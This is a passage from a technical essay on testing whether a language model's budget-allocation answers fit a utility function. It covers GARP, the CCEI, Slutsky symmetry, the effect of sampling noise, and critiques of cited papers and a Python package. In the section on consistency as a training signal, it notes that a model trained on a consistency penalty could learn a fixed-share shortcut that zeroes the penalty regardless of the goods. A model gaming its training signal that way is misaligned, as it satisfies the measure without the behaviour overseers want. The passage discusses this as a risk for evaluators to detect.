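If the choices contradict each other, no suitable numbers exist. In the earlier example, the assistant chose each of (4, 2) and (2, 4) when the other cost 2 dollars less than the budget. The inequalities would require u_2 ≤ u_1 − 2λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − 2λ_2, and adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible. For larger sets, a computer can search for the numbers by linear programming, with 2N unknowns and about N² constraints, or check GARP directly in a number of steps proportional to N³.

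The assistant could have afforded its first order in all six later questions, but each later bundle would have cost more than 100 dollars at the original prices. Among the later questions, it passed over a bundle it bought in another one only twice. When sandwiches cost 1.10 dollars, it could have afforded the bundle it bought when coffee cost 0.90, and when sandwiches cost 0.90, it could have afforded the bundle it bought when coffee cost 1.10. These comparisons don't form a loop, so the seven orders satisfy GARP and fit a utility function.

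### Can the utility function be smooth?

The function U above has kinks where its planes meet, but the seven orders also fit a smooth utility function. Chiappori and Rochet (1987) showed in *Revealed Preferences and Differentiable Demand* that choices fit a utility function that is increasing, strongly concave and infinitely differentiable if they meet a condition slightly stronger than GARP. The data must satisfy the strong axiom, which excludes loops even when the buyer could only just afford the bundles passed over, and the buyer must never choose the same bundle at two different sets of prices, after each set is divided by its budget.

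The second requirement is needed because a smooth utility function has only one slope at each bundle, and that slope has to match relative prices. A buyer who takes one cup with one saucer at any prices has a utility function with a kink. Lee and Wong (2005) proved in *Revealed preference and differentiable demand* that the strong axiom alone is enough if the aim is only a smooth demand function.

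The assistant's seven orders meet both requirements, so a buyer with a smooth utility function could have placed them. That buyer's Slutsky matrix would be symmetric wherever its demand is smooth. An asymmetric estimate therefore does not refute utility maximisation on data that contain no revealed-preference loop.

This is possible because the two estimates average slopes over different prices. The 20.3 covers coffee prices from 0.90 to 1.10 dollars, and the 7.8 covers the same range of sandwich prices. Symmetry requires the two effects to be equal at the starting budget, but their shared value can change as soon as either price moves. The starting value must differ from one of the averages by at least 6.25, so the consistent buyer's responses would have to change by roughly that much within 10 cents of the starting prices.

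Smaller steps don't remove this possibility. With steps of 1 cent, the same bundles are affordable in the same questions, so the seven orders still satisfy GARP. The consistent buyer's responses would have to change by about 6 units per dollar within one cent. An experimenter can reasonably find this implausible and reject utility maximisation, but the rejection then depends on an assumption about how quickly responses can change. It is sensible to state that assumption and report the GARP result next to the estimated matrix.

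Without such an assumption, a finite data set constrains slopes very little. Hjertstrand and Jones (2013), in *What Do Revealed Preference Axioms Reveal about Elasticities of Demand?*, derive the demand responses of a smooth buyer that fits data meeting Chiappori and Rochet's condition. These responses depend on a positive number that the data limit only from above. As this number approaches zero, so does substitution between every pair of goods at every observed budget. A buyer whose orders differ greatly from one budget to the next may therefore hardly respond to small price changes at any of those budgets.

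### Loops that expose asymmetry

Finite data can still refute symmetry and negative semi-definiteness jointly. Aguiar and Serrano (2018) consider every smooth demand function that passes through the observed choices and spends the whole budget. They show that the choices contain a revealed-preference loop if and only if the Slutsky matrix of every such function violates at least one of the two conditions somewhere. They then look for the function whose matrix needs the smallest correction, using the same measure of size as before. This correction is zero when the choices satisfy the strong axiom and positive otherwise.

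The length of the loops indicates which condition fails. A loop of two choices means that negative semi-definiteness fails in every interpolation. Aguiar and Serrano conclude that if the data contain only longer loops, symmetry fails in every interpolation. Their proof infers that the interpolation has no two-choice loops because the data have none, which does not follow. An interpolation can remain symmetric by violating negative semi-definiteness at budgets the experimenter never offered. The safer conclusion is that any interpolation of such data that satisfies negative semi-definiteness must violate symmetry.

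A loop of this kind can show that the choices of the assistant with c = 0.5 don't fit a utility function. Suppose the experimenter moves prices around the assistant's Ville cycle in 20-cent steps, and at each step sets the budget so that the assistant can just afford its previous order. After 20 steps, the prices are back where they started and the budget is 98.79 dollars.

| Stage | Prices | Budget |
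|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 1) | 100.00 |
| After 5 steps | (1, 2, 1) | 129.68 |
| After 10 steps | (2, 2, 1) | 167.13 |
| After 15 steps | (2, 1, 1) | 128.88 |
| After 20 steps | (1, 1, 1) | 98.79 |

The assistant could always have repeated its previous order, so a utility function would have to rank each order at least as high as the one before. But the order from step 19 costs only 98.79 dollars at the original prices, when the assistant had 100 dollars and chose the first order instead. The first order and the next 19 therefore violate GARP, and showing this requires no assumption about smoothness.

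Shorter loops might also work, but when price changes are small, there is a limit to how short they can be. *Real income growth and revealed preference inconsistency* (Jerison and Jerison, 2001) uses the Slutsky matrix to calculate how many observations are enough to detect an inconsistency. It also proposes an index of local inconsistency, the average of v_t'S(v_t − v_{t−1}) around a loop of small price changes v_t. If some loop of a given length makes the index positive, that many choices can violate GARP. For the assistant at equal prices, this takes five choices if c = 1, ten if c = 0.5 and 27 if c = 0.1.

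Paul Samuelson asked in 1953 whether excluding loops up to some fixed length would guarantee the strong axiom. With two goods, excluding contradictions between pairs of choices is enough. Wayne Shafer, who devised the assistant's demand function, showed in 1977 that with three goods no fixed length is enough. An experimenter who checks every group of five or ten answers can therefore miss a buyer whose Slutsky matrix is slightly asymmetric.

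A Ville cycle requires a continuum of data, but *A Discrete Characterization of Slutsky Symmetry* (Jerison and Jerison, 1996) characterises symmetry by "antisymmetric" cycles of only three or four observations. Given Shafer's result, these cycles cannot always violate GARP. The assistant's first, second and fourth orders in the table of seven illustrate how three observations can carry information about symmetry without contradicting each other. When each bundle is valued at the prices of the question before it in the loop, the costs add up to 308.00 dollars in one direction around the loop and 308.13 in the other. The two totals are equal for the buyer that always spends 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent. For small price changes, the gap is approximately the difference between S_21 and S_12 times the square of the step, here 12.5 × 0.01. A gap at one step size is still compatible with a utility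 function, for the same reason that the asymmetric estimate is.

Aguiar and Serrano tested their interpolation method on simulated orders from this family of assistants. For c = 0.5, the true squared size of the correction is 0.0241 (in their unit-free version, averaged over prices and budgets). With 50 randomly chosen budgets, their estimates ranged from 0.0239 to 0.0246. These estimates are impressively close, but orders from so few random budgets are unlikely to contain one of the long loops needed to show that this assistant's choices don't fit a utility function, and without a loop the smallest correction over all interpolations is zero. The method probably recovers the asymmetry because it searches only among piecewise polynomial curves with limited flexibility, so the result again depends largely on assuming smoothness. In a supplement, they apply the method to an experiment in which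 people divided money among assets in 50 tasks, and failures of symmetry were more common than failures of negative semi-definiteness.

### Scoring a violation

One slip in a hundred answers is enough to violate GARP, so economists also measure how serious the violations are. The most common score is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973. It relaxes the test by counting a bundle as passed over only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of the budget. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which the choices pass this weaker test.

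The assistant spent 10 dollars on (4, 2) when (2, 4) would have cost 8, and 10 dollars on (2, 4) when (4, 2) would have cost 8. Both comparisons count when e is above 0.8, so the choices clash, but neither counts when e is below 0.8. The CCEI is therefore 0.8, which economists often interpret to mean that the buyer could have reached the same satisfaction with 80 per cent of the money. A longer loop is broken as soon as one of its comparisons stops counting, so its score is the highest ratio of cost to budget in the loop.

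The money pump index measures what a trader could earn from a loop, as a share of what the assistant spends. The trader buys (4, 2) for 8 dollars at prices (1, 2) and sells it to the assistant for 10 at prices (2, 1), then buys (2, 4) for 8 at prices (2, 1) and sells it to the assistant for 10 at prices (1, 2). The profit is 4 dollars on spending of 20, or 0.2. *Slutsky Matrix Norms and Revealed Preference Tests of Consumer Behaviour* (Aguiar and Serrano, 2015) defines the index for a whole data set as the largest such ratio over all its loops.

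One of the two scores can show a violation when the other shows none. In the earlier loop of single-unit purchases A, B and C, the bundle the buyer passed over cost exactly the budget in two cases and 1 out of 1.5 in the third. Any e below 1 removes the two exact ties and breaks the loop, so the CCEI is 1 even though GARP fails. The money pump index is 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. But it would have dropped to zero if the buyer had spent 1.01 on B instead of 1, because B would then have been slightly too expensive when the buyer chose A.

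The assistant's 20-choice loop has the same problem with ties, because every budget but the first exactly covers the previous order. The experimenter can avoid ties by adding about 0.06 per cent to the budget at each step, so that it returns to 100 dollars at the end of the loop. Every comparison is then strict, and the loop scores 0.9994. The usual thresholds for near-rational behaviour are 0.95 and 0.99, so this assistant would pass easily even though its Slutsky matrix needs a 30 per cent correction.

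One reason is that the CCEI measures wasted money, while the size of the Slutsky correction measures how badly someone would predict the buyer's responses by assuming it has a utility function. Aguiar and Serrano illustrate this difference with simulations in which the CCEI is 0.965 but the correction is enormous. Those figures deserve little weight because they come from values of c above 2, where the formulas give negative amounts of coffee and sandwiches at equal prices. The seven orders at the start of this section show the same difference with possible purchases, since their CCEI is 1.

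Another reason is that the CCEI depends on how much prices vary in the experiment. Take the buyer that holds two goods in proportion to their prices, and ask it to spend the same budget at prices (k, 1) and (1, k):

| k | CCEI |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 1.1 | 0.995 |
| 1.01 | 0.99995 |

The buyer follows the same irrational rule in every row. For small price changes, the loss shrinks with the square of the change. Aguiar and Serrano extend this result to loops of any length. Scores of 0.99 for two AI systems are therefore comparable only if both systems faced similar budgets.

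### Consistency as a training signal

The budget questions that Andrews proposes for language models can provide both an evaluation score and a training penalty. The penalty is 1 − CCEI, which is zero when the choices fit a utility function and grows as they become less consistent. Andrews prefers the CCEI to the money pump index for this purpose because it changes gradually as the model adjusts its allocations, whereas the money pump index can jump. He describes similar penalties for probability estimates and bets on uncertain events.

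Training on such a penalty would need no human ratings. A program generates prices and budgets, the model allocates the money, and the program calculates the score. Andrews suggests that a second model could look for budget problems that the first one fails. He would also describe the same problem in several ways and count any resulting contradictions as real failures, since users would encounter them too.

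If prices are drawn at random under the conditions described earlier, it is virtually certain that the penalty is zero only when GARP holds. To prove this, Andrews fixes one bundle the model bought and considers the prices in a different question. A tie occurs when the bundle costs exactly the budget in that question, p_t·x_s = w_t, and independent draws from continuous distributions satisfy this equation with probability zero. Without ties, every comparison in a loop that violates GARP is strict, so each bundle passed over costs less than the budget. The highest ratio of cost to budget in the loop is then below 1, and the CCEI can't exceed that ratio.

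GARP is necessary and sufficient for a finite set of answers to fit a utility function. If a model's answers satisfy GARP, no other test of the same answers, including Slutsky symmetry, can show that they don't fit one. An asymmetric estimate from those answers can still justify further questions or a claim about smooth demand.

Andrews presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals, because a consistent model can still have terrible objectives. Training on the penalties could also teach a model the fixed-share shortcut, which reduces them to zero whatever the goods are. Tests with unfamiliar goods, or with goods that clearly affect each other's usefulness, would help detect this shortcut.

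### How often would random choices pass?

Passing GARP means little if almost any choices would have passed. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) measure this by the share of all possible ways to spend the budgets that would satisfy GARP, which equals the chance that a buyer who splits every budget completely at random would pass. In their example with two budgets, this share is about 0.82 with two goods and 0.95 with three.

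They prove that, for a fixed number of budgets, the share approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In their notation, with K goods,

A_K ≥ 1 − C·exp(−cK)

where A_K is the share, C depends on the number of budgets, and c is a positive constant (unrelated to the assistant's c). The theorem assumes that price ratios stay within fixed bounds and that relative prices continue to differ between budgets as goods are added.

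The proof starts from the fact that every loop must include a step where prices, relative to the budget, are higher on average than when the buyer chose the bundle it now rejects. The buyer can afford that bundle only if it consists mostly of goods whose prices happen to be low. A random split among two or three goods is often lopsided in this way, but a random split among many goods nearly always spreads the money widely, so the bundle's cost follows the average price and exceeds the budget.

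The share of random choices that pass doesn't have to rise with every extra good. If the assistant has 10 dollars to spend at prices (2, 1) and again at (1, 2), a third of each budget line is affordable at the other prices, so one in nine random pairs of orders clashes and 89 per cent pass. Adding juice at 1 dollar in both questions doesn't change this figure, because a good with the same price in both doesn't affect whether an order from one budget is affordable in the other.

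In simulations with prices as varied as those in American grocery data, the test quickly loses power as the number of goods grows. With 10 budgets, more than 90 per cent of random behaviour passes once there are 9 goods. With 20 budgets, this happens at 13 goods, and even with 50 budgets, 95 per cent passes by 20 goods. Language models can answer far more questions than human subjects, which helps, but each further batch of questions adds less power than the last.

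Symmetry appears to become more demanding as the number of goods grows. It imposes no restrictions with two goods, one with three and 36 with ten, and randomly chosen slopes would almost never satisfy all 36 equations. By contrast, in Crawford and Tian's simulations with 10 goods and 20 budgets, 77 per cent of random behaviour satisfies GARP. These results are compatible because the 36 equations concern slopes, which the experimenter can estimate only by assuming that responses change gradually. With more goods, a Slutsky test's power to reject comes more from that assumption and less from contradictions among the answers.

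Some designs make GARP harder to pass:

| Design | Goods | Budgets | Share of random behaviour that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery-like prices | 20 | 25 | 0.99 |
| At least one good always cheap enough to buy in quantity | 20 | 25 | 0.60 |
| Prices half as varied | 20 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Grocery-like prices | 24 | 10 | 0.9996 |
| The same, with GARP also tested within 3 groups of 8 goods | 24 | 10 | at most 0.73 |
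| The same, with GARP also tested within 6 groups of 4 goods | 24 | 10 | at most 0.07 |

The design in the second row comes from a 2014 experiment by Syngjoo Choi and colleagues, who discarded budgets that could buy only small amounts of every good. Less varied prices help because the budgets then cross more often. Testing within groups is very effective, but it also assumes that the buyer's ranking of bundles within a group does not depend on what it buys elsewhere. A buyer that wants more bread when it has more soup could fail this test and still have a utility function. A simpler remedy for an AI system is to offer only three to five goods at a time.

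Less varied prices make the CCEI less informative. If every price stays within 1 per cent of its value in the other questions and the budget is fixed, any bundle from one question costs at least 99 per cent of the budget in another. Even random choices then score 0.99 or more. The experimenter should report whether the choices pass the test, or compare the score with those of simulated random buyers facing the same budgets.

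A design that catches random choice may also miss a systematic inconsistency. Random answers to the seven compensated questions would rarely satisfy GARP, because the budgets lie close together and cross, yet the asymmetric assistant passes. Catching the assistant's inconsistency requires budgets in the right order. Crawford and Tian tested a design that, like the 20-choice loop, sets each new budget so that the buyer can just afford its last bundle. Their design draws the next prices at random. With 10 goods and 20 budgets, it raised the pass rate for random behaviour from 77 to 97 per cent, because large price changes pushed the budgets too far apart to cross. They recommend such designs only where prices vary little or follow a careful sequence. A suitable sequence for the office assistant takes the prices around the loop in small steps, once in each direction, because only one direction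 leaves the assistant with a smaller budget at the end.

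## How does randomness in the answers affect the test?

A language model usually picks each word at random from weighted candidates, so it can give different allocations when asked the same question twice. The experimenter therefore has to decide whether to test individual answers, the average answer, or the whole distribution of answers at each budget.

Testing single answers can give a different verdict from testing their average. Suppose a buyer with no preferences splits 10 dollars between coffees and sandwiches at random, with every split equally likely. If the experimenter asks once at prices (2, 1) and once at (1, 2), one pair of answers in nine violates WARP. But on average the buyer spends 5 dollars on each good at any prices, like the half-and-half assistant, so the average order passes both Slutsky conditions. The spread of answers also looks rational, because a crowd of consistent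 buyers, each with fixed budget shares, would produce the same spread at every budget if the shares ranged evenly from 0 to 1.

*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2016) develops a test of whether a population of rational consumers could have produced a given spread of answers. In the two-question example, a consistent buyer can pick a bundle that is also affordable at the other question's prices in at most one of the questions. The share of such picks in the first question plus the share in the second must therefore be no more than 1. The random splitter makes such picks a third of the time in each question, so it passes. A model that made them 60 per cent of the time in both questions would fail.

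When a model's answers vary randomly, single answers matter most if the agent makes one irreversible purchase. The average matters more if the agent divides the same budget every day, and the spread of the answers is relevant if the model adopts a different persona in each context. The Slutsky matrix is calculated from a demand function, and averaging the answers at each combination of prices and budget gives such a function.

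Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, changes what the experimenter measures. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that choosing a word is equivalent to adding a random term to each candidate word's score and taking the highest total, with temperature as the scale of the random term. At zero temperature, the model gives its most likely answer. If its answer at a higher temperature is 40 hours with probability 0.51 and 20 hours with probability 0.49, its answer at zero temperature is always 40, although the average was about 30.

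### How many answers does a slope need?

Suppose coffee, sandwiches and juice each start at 1 dollar, and a buyer with 100 dollars spends on average 37.5 per cent on coffee, 37.5 per cent on sandwiches and 25 per cent on juice. Each quantity varies with a standard deviation σ of 5 units. A compensated rise of 10 cents in the price of coffee lowers the average order from 37.5 coffees to 35.4, a drop much smaller than σ. If the variation follows a bell curve, about 17 per cent of pairs of single answers violate WARP, even though the average behaviour fits a utility function.

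Averaging reduces the noise. With n independent answers to each question, the average has variance σ²/n. The central difference, the two-sided slope estimate used earlier, divides the difference between two such averages by 2h, where h is the price step. That difference has a variance of 2σ²/n, so the standard error of the slope, the typical size of its error, is

σ/(h√(2n))

A symmetry check compares two such slopes, so the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times that of a single slope, which gives σ/(h√n). For the office assistant with c = 0.5, the true gap S_21 − S_12 is 12.5. With σ = 5 and h = 0.1, the experimenter needs about 156 answers to each of four questions, or 625 in all, to reduce the standard error to 4. A conventional test at the 5 per cent level would then detect the asymmetry about 88 per cent of the time. With c = 0.1 the gap is only 2.5, and the same detection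 rate requires 25 times as many answers.

Larger price steps are cheaper but introduce bias, because the central difference then averages the slope over a wider range of prices. For this assistant the bias grows roughly with the square of the step:

| Price step | Answers needed for a standard error of 4 | Bias in the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 62,500 | 0.0001 |
| 10 cents | 625 | 0.01 |
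| 50 cents | 25 | 0.2 |

With 625 answers, the combined error is smallest at a step of about 70 cents, where the standard error is 0.6 and the bias is 0.4. The best step shrinks so slowly that it halves only when there are 64 times as many answers. An experimenter who doesn't know the demand function can't calculate the bias, but can measure each slope with two different steps and check that the two estimates agree within their standard errors.

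Errors in the starting bundle, which sets the compensation, are easier to control. In the office example, overestimating average coffee purchases by δ raises S_21 by 0.375δ. With 100 answers to the starting question, δ would typically be about 0.5 and the error in S_21 about 0.2, which is small compared with 4. It also helps to interleave the questions about price rises and price falls, so that a change in the provider's system doesn't affect only one kind.

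Testing many pairs of goods separately produces false alarms. With ten goods there are 36 independent symmetry restrictions. If their errors were independent, 36 tests at the 5 per cent level would wrongly reject symmetry at least once 84 per cent of the time. A joint test of all the gaps avoids this. Failing to reject symmetry does not establish it, so the experimenter should report a range for each gap. For example, an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 4 is compatible with gaps from about −7 to 9.

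### The eigenvalue at zero

A common way to check negative semi-definiteness is to average each mirrored pair of entries in the Slutsky matrix and compute the eigenvalues of the result. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly purchases respond to one independent direction of price change, and a positive one means that purchases move in the same direction as prices. If any positive eigenvalue counts as a failure, this check rejects rational buyers at least half the time when the data are noisy.

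The reason is homogeneity. Since Sp = 0, the true matrix of any utility maximiser has an eigenvalue of exactly zero in the direction of the price vector p. Write the estimated matrix as S + E, where E contains the errors. Its largest eigenvalue is at least as large as its value in the price direction:

λ_max ≥ p'(S + E)p/(p'p) = p'Ep/(p'p)

If positive and negative errors are equally likely, the right-hand side is positive half the time, and the largest eigenvalue is then positive too. More data makes the errors smaller but does not make positive errors less likely, so the failure rate stays at half or more.

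For the buyer who spends 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent, the true eigenvalues are 0, −28.1 and −37.5. If the estimate of coffee's response to its own price is 1 unit too high and everything else is exact, the largest eigenvalue becomes 0.34 and the buyer fails. If the estimate is 1 unit too low, the buyer passes. Every rational buyer fails if the estimation method forces budget exhaustion on the matrix (p'S = 0) but leaves homogeneity free, because the value in the price direction is exactly zero but the estimated Sp is not, so some direction close to p always gives a positive value.

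The remedy is to test only price changes at right angles to the price vector p. At equal prices with three goods, these are the combinations of (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2). The buyer's eigenvalues for these changes are −28.1 and −37.5, so errors of about 3 in the matrix entries would almost never make either eigenvalue positive. Removing one good's row and column has the same effect, as in the two-condition check on the folding and weather entries in the computing example.

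Even the restricted check needs a margin for error. A buyer who always takes the goods in fixed proportions never substitutes one for another, so the true eigenvalues of its Slutsky matrix are all zero. With three goods, and errors that favour no direction, the restricted check would still find a positive eigenvalue for this buyer about 85 per cent of the time. The experimenter therefore has to test whether a positive eigenvalue is larger than the errors can explain.

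### How economists test the conditions

Economists face the same problem in household surveys, where purchases vary greatly between people with the same budget. Early tests assumed a particular formula for demand, so, as Gunsilius and Sithole point out, a rejection could mean either that symmetry fails or that the formula is wrong.

Lewbel (1995), in *Consistent nonparametric hypothesis tests with an application to Slutsky symmetry*, avoids the formula by estimating slopes from observations at nearby budgets. The estimate at any one budget is imprecise, but an average over many budgets is much more precise. The test therefore checks symmetry using a set of averages that should all be zero. Lewbel applied it to British survey data. Quantities are easier to estimate than slopes, so the test that Haag, Hoderlein and Pendakur (2009) propose in *Testing and imposing Slutsky symmetry in nonparametric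 demand systems* can treat the quantity x_j in the Slutsky formula as known. Symmetry then becomes a simple linear restriction on the slopes. The starting-bundle error in the office example is small for the same reason.

Both tests treat the average purchase at each budget as the demand of a single consumer, as Kono notes. Hoderlein (2007), in *How Many Consumers are Rational?*, shows when this is legitimate. If the choosers differ, then

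average of S_ij = S_ij of average demand + Cov(∂x_i/∂w, x_j)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if choosers who buy more of good j also spend more of an extra dollar on good i. Symmetric individuals produce symmetric average demand only if this covariance is the same when i and j change places. In the earlier example of a model with two personas, the one who bought more folding hours also spent extra money on weather. The covariance for that pair is 5, while the mirrored covariance is zero because both personas bought 30 weather hours. This accounts for the whole asymmetry of 5.

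For negative semi-definiteness, Dette, Hoderlein and Neumeyer (2011), in *Testing Multivariate Economic Restrictions Using Quantiles*, use the whole spread of purchases. (A journal version followed in 2016.) They remove one good to avoid the zero eigenvalue and choose a list of weights b for the others. For each budget they find a quantile k of the weighted total b'x, such as the level that 30 per cent of people fall below. If everyone's Slutsky matrix is negative semi-definite, then

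b'∇_p k + k · ∂k/∂w ≤ 0

where ∇_p k is the list of k's responses to each price. The left-hand side equals the average of b'Sb among the people whose weighted total is exactly k. The test takes its largest value over many weights and quantiles and compares it with a critical value from a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled data to show how much the result varies by chance.

The method assumes that, among otherwise similar people, preferences are unrelated to prices and budgets. In an experiment on a language model, randomly assigning questions to contexts satisfies this assumption, unless the prices themselves influence which persona the model adopts.

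Dette and colleagues tested the method on simulated populations in which some people had a matrix that was not negative semi-definite:

| Share of people violating the condition | Rejections with 3,000 people | Rejections with 6,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 24% |
| 25% | 28% | 38% |
| 65% | 59% | 64% |
| 93% | 90% | 91% |

A standard check on the largest eigenvalue of the average matrix never rejected the condition when 44 per cent of people violated it and always rejected it when 82 per cent did. The quantile test can therefore detect a minority of violators that the average hides. It often misses a small minority, however, because rational people with similar purchases can outweigh the violators. In Canadian data on 6,952 single renters, Dette and colleagues found that rationality acceptably described spending on food at home, meals out, rent and clothing.

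### A ready-made test

PrefGraph, a Python package for analysing choice data, includes a function that estimates a Slutsky matrix and reports whether the data fit a utility function. Its source code shows that neither of its two main methods is suitable for testing a model.

The default method fits a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity, using the logarithms of all prices and of total spending. This is labelled local polynomial regression in the documentation, but the code fits one line to all the data. The method then calculates the Slutsky matrix at the average prices, quantities and spending. The data pass if each mirrored pair of entries differs by at most 10 per cent of the larger entry and no eigenvalue of the full matrix exceeds one millionth.

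The eigenvalue check includes the price direction, and averaging adds another problem, even without noise. Suppose a buyer always spends exactly 50, 30 and 20 per cent of its budget on three goods. It answers 16 questions, covering every combination of prices of 1 or 2 dollars and budgets of 80 or 120. The line fits perfectly, and the method finds a symmetric matrix. But the average bundle, (37.5, 22.5, 15), costs 112.50 dollars at the average prices, while average spending is 100. The matrix at this impossible point has a positive eigenvalue of about 2.1, so the check rejects the buyer even though it has a textbook utility function.

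If every question has the same budget, the code can't separate the effect of spending from the constant in the regression, but it still returns a number. For the same buyer with a budget of 100 dollars, the code would estimate, in exact arithmetic, that a 1 per cent larger budget raises purchases of the three goods by about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 per cent, when all three should rise by 1 per cent. All three pairs of entries then also fail the 10 per cent check.

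The tolerance also doesn't account for sampling error. If the true values of two entries are both 14 and their estimated difference has a standard error of 4, a perfectly symmetric buyer would fail about seven times in ten. The function calculates a p-value (the probability of getting an eigenvalue this large by chance) but doesn't use it in the verdict or return it. A separate function uses a bootstrap, though it still includes the price direction.

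The other main method assumes Stone–Geary demand, in which a buyer first takes a minimum quantity of each good and then divides the remaining money M in fixed shares β. The code computes each off-diagonal entry as β_i β_j M/(p_i p_j), which is the same when i and j are swapped, so the matrix is symmetric whatever the data. The code also makes the diagonal entries more negative than the correct formula does, and the matrix is always negative semi-definite. With positive prices and non-negative quantities, every buyer passes, including one that chooses at random.

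### One answer from each chooser

When each chooser answers only once, more answers cannot solve the symmetry problem. Kono proves this for repeated cross-sections, surveys that question new people each time. The average Slutsky entry in such a population is

average of S_ij = ∂(average x_i)/∂p_j + average of (x_j · ∂x_i/∂w)

The survey shows the first term directly. The second requires knowing how a person who buys x_j would respond to a larger budget, and the survey never observes anyone at two budgets. But if the mirrored entry is added, the product rule gives

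x_j · ∂x_i/∂w + x_i · ∂x_j/∂w = ∂(x_i x_j)/∂w

and the survey does show how the average of x_i x_j changes with the budget. The data therefore determine the sum S_ij + S_ji but not how it divides between the two entries.

Kono completes the proof by showing that, under regularity conditions, every continuous way of dividing the sums fits some population with exactly the observed purchases. Kono chooses a rule for how purchases respond to small changes in prices and budget, then uses it to derive the distribution of purchases at every other budget from the distribution at one. Equal halves are one such division, so a symmetric average matrix is always compatible with the data. Negative semi-definiteness is unaffected by how the sums are divided because v'Sv depends only on the sums themselves.

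Assuming limits on how strongly purchases respond to the budget can restore some of the test's power. In the office example, suppose a 1 per cent larger budget raises purchases of each good by between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. Under Kono's bounds, the average gap between S_21 and S_12 can then lie up to about 14 on either side of its central estimate. The assistant's central estimate is 12.5, so the gap could be zero and symmetry can't be ruled out. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, the margin shrinks to about 5.6, which is small enough to reject symmetry.

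Gunsilius and Sithole argued in 2025 that finer features of the spread make individual symmetry testable. They look at quantiles of one good among people who buy the same amount of another, and derive an equation that symmetric populations should satisfy. In the February 2026 version of their paper, however, the correction terms cancel the slopes they are meant to correct, so the equation reduces to 0 = 0 for every population. The formula behind the equation also gives an average response of 0 instead of −1 when a one-dollar price rise lowers everyone's purchases of one good by one unit and leaves the other good unchanged. Their result therefore does not yet settle whether single answers can reveal asymmetry.

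Asking one language model many times avoids Kono's problem if every context has the same chooser and its answers vary only by noise around its average. If each new context draws a new persona, the experiment is a repeated cross-section. Kono notes that observing each individual twice would be enough to identify the average Slutsky matrix.

The experimenter can achieve this without showing the model its earlier answers by asking each question in a separate copy of one saved context. If the model describes its priorities for the budget before the context is saved, every copy starts from the same priorities, and the experimenter can base the compensation on that context's starting bundle. The false asymmetry in the two-persona example would then disappear.

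This design also needs fewer answers, because stable differences between personas cancel when the model answers both the price-rise and price-fall questions from the same saved contexts. If these differences make up 16 of the 25 units of variance in the office example, the remaining standard deviation is 3 and the test needs about 225 answers instead of 625. But copying a saved context does not hold fixed any randomness that arises after the save. If the model settles on a persona only while writing its answer, each persona still answers only once.

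### Noise that preserves symmetry

The random splitter has a symmetric average matrix without any preferences, and the same is true of a wider class of noisy choosers. Garnier-Brun, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2022), in *Bounded Rationality and Animal Spirits*, borrow a model from statistical physics in which a buyer always spends the whole budget and picks bundle x with probability proportional to exp(βu(x)). Here u is a utility function and β measures how closely the buyer follows it. At β = 0 the buyer chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect maximiser. They derive the Slutsky matrix of its average purchases:

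S_ij = −Γ · C_ij − ∂C_ij/∂w

C_ij is the covariance between the quantities of goods i and j across repeated choices at the same budget. Γ is the rate at which the logarithm of the sum of the exp(βu(x)) terms grows with the budget. Because C_ij = C_ji, the matrix is symmetric at any β.

For example, if a buyer splits 90 dollars at random among three goods that cost 1 dollar each, the covariance between any two quantities is −225 and Γ is 2/90. Each of the formula's two terms then contributes 5, so S_12 is 10. S_12 is also 10 for a buyer who always spends exactly a third of the budget on each good.

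The noise can still distort the preferences an experimenter would infer. If the underlying utility is 0.5 ln x_1 + 0.3 ln x_2 + 0.2 ln x_3, a perfect maximiser spends 50, 30 and 20 per cent on the three goods. At β = 10 the average shares are about 46, 31 and 23 per cent, and the average demand fits a different utility function from the one that generated the choices.

Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, reaches a similar result for a buyer who meets the budget only on average. Bhandari's matrix is −βλC, where C is the covariance matrix and λ is the value of an extra dollar. It leaves out part of the compensation and so does not satisfy Sp = 0. Adding the missing part gives

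S = −βλ(C − Cpp'C/(p'Cp))

which is symmetric, and also negative semi-definite if the buyer would like to spend more than the budget. Single choices can still form revealed-preference cycles, and these become rarer as β grows.

Bhandari's result shows that the two conditions can hold on average for a buyer who follows its ranking very loosely, or who ranks all bundles equally. Bhandari goes too far in concluding that the conditions come from the budget and the form of the noise, and would hold even if the buyer had no transitive preferences. The derivation gives every bundle a fixed score regardless of prices, and such a score is already a transitive ranking.

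A language model's probabilities have the same exponential form, with temperature in place of 1/β, but its scores depend on the whole prompt, including the prices. The symmetry result applies only if the prices affect which bundles are affordable without changing the relative scores of the affordable bundles. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, so an asymmetric average matrix counts against a fixed utility function with this kind of noise, as well as against exact maximisation.

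Symmetry can also fail when choosers influence each other. Garnier-Brun and colleagues simulated buyers who like a good more as the average amount bought rises. Beyond a certain strength of influence, purchases concentrate on one product. Near that point, each buyer's matrix becomes clearly asymmetric, even with no randomness, because a price change alters what the others buy and so alters the buyer's tastes. Its eigenvalues still stay at or below zero. The matrix of the group's average purchases remains symmetric if all the buyers are identical and everyone receives the compensation. An experimenter testing agents that can see each other's orders could find asymmetry in each agent but not in the group.

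### Probabilities in place of samples

Many models can report the probability of each candidate word as well as the word they chose. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2026; first posted in 2025) uses these probabilities in place of sampled choices. Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o to choose between Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies and neither, with 1,000 runs at each of 16 Pampers prices. In each run they recorded the choice and the probabilities at the first word that determined it.

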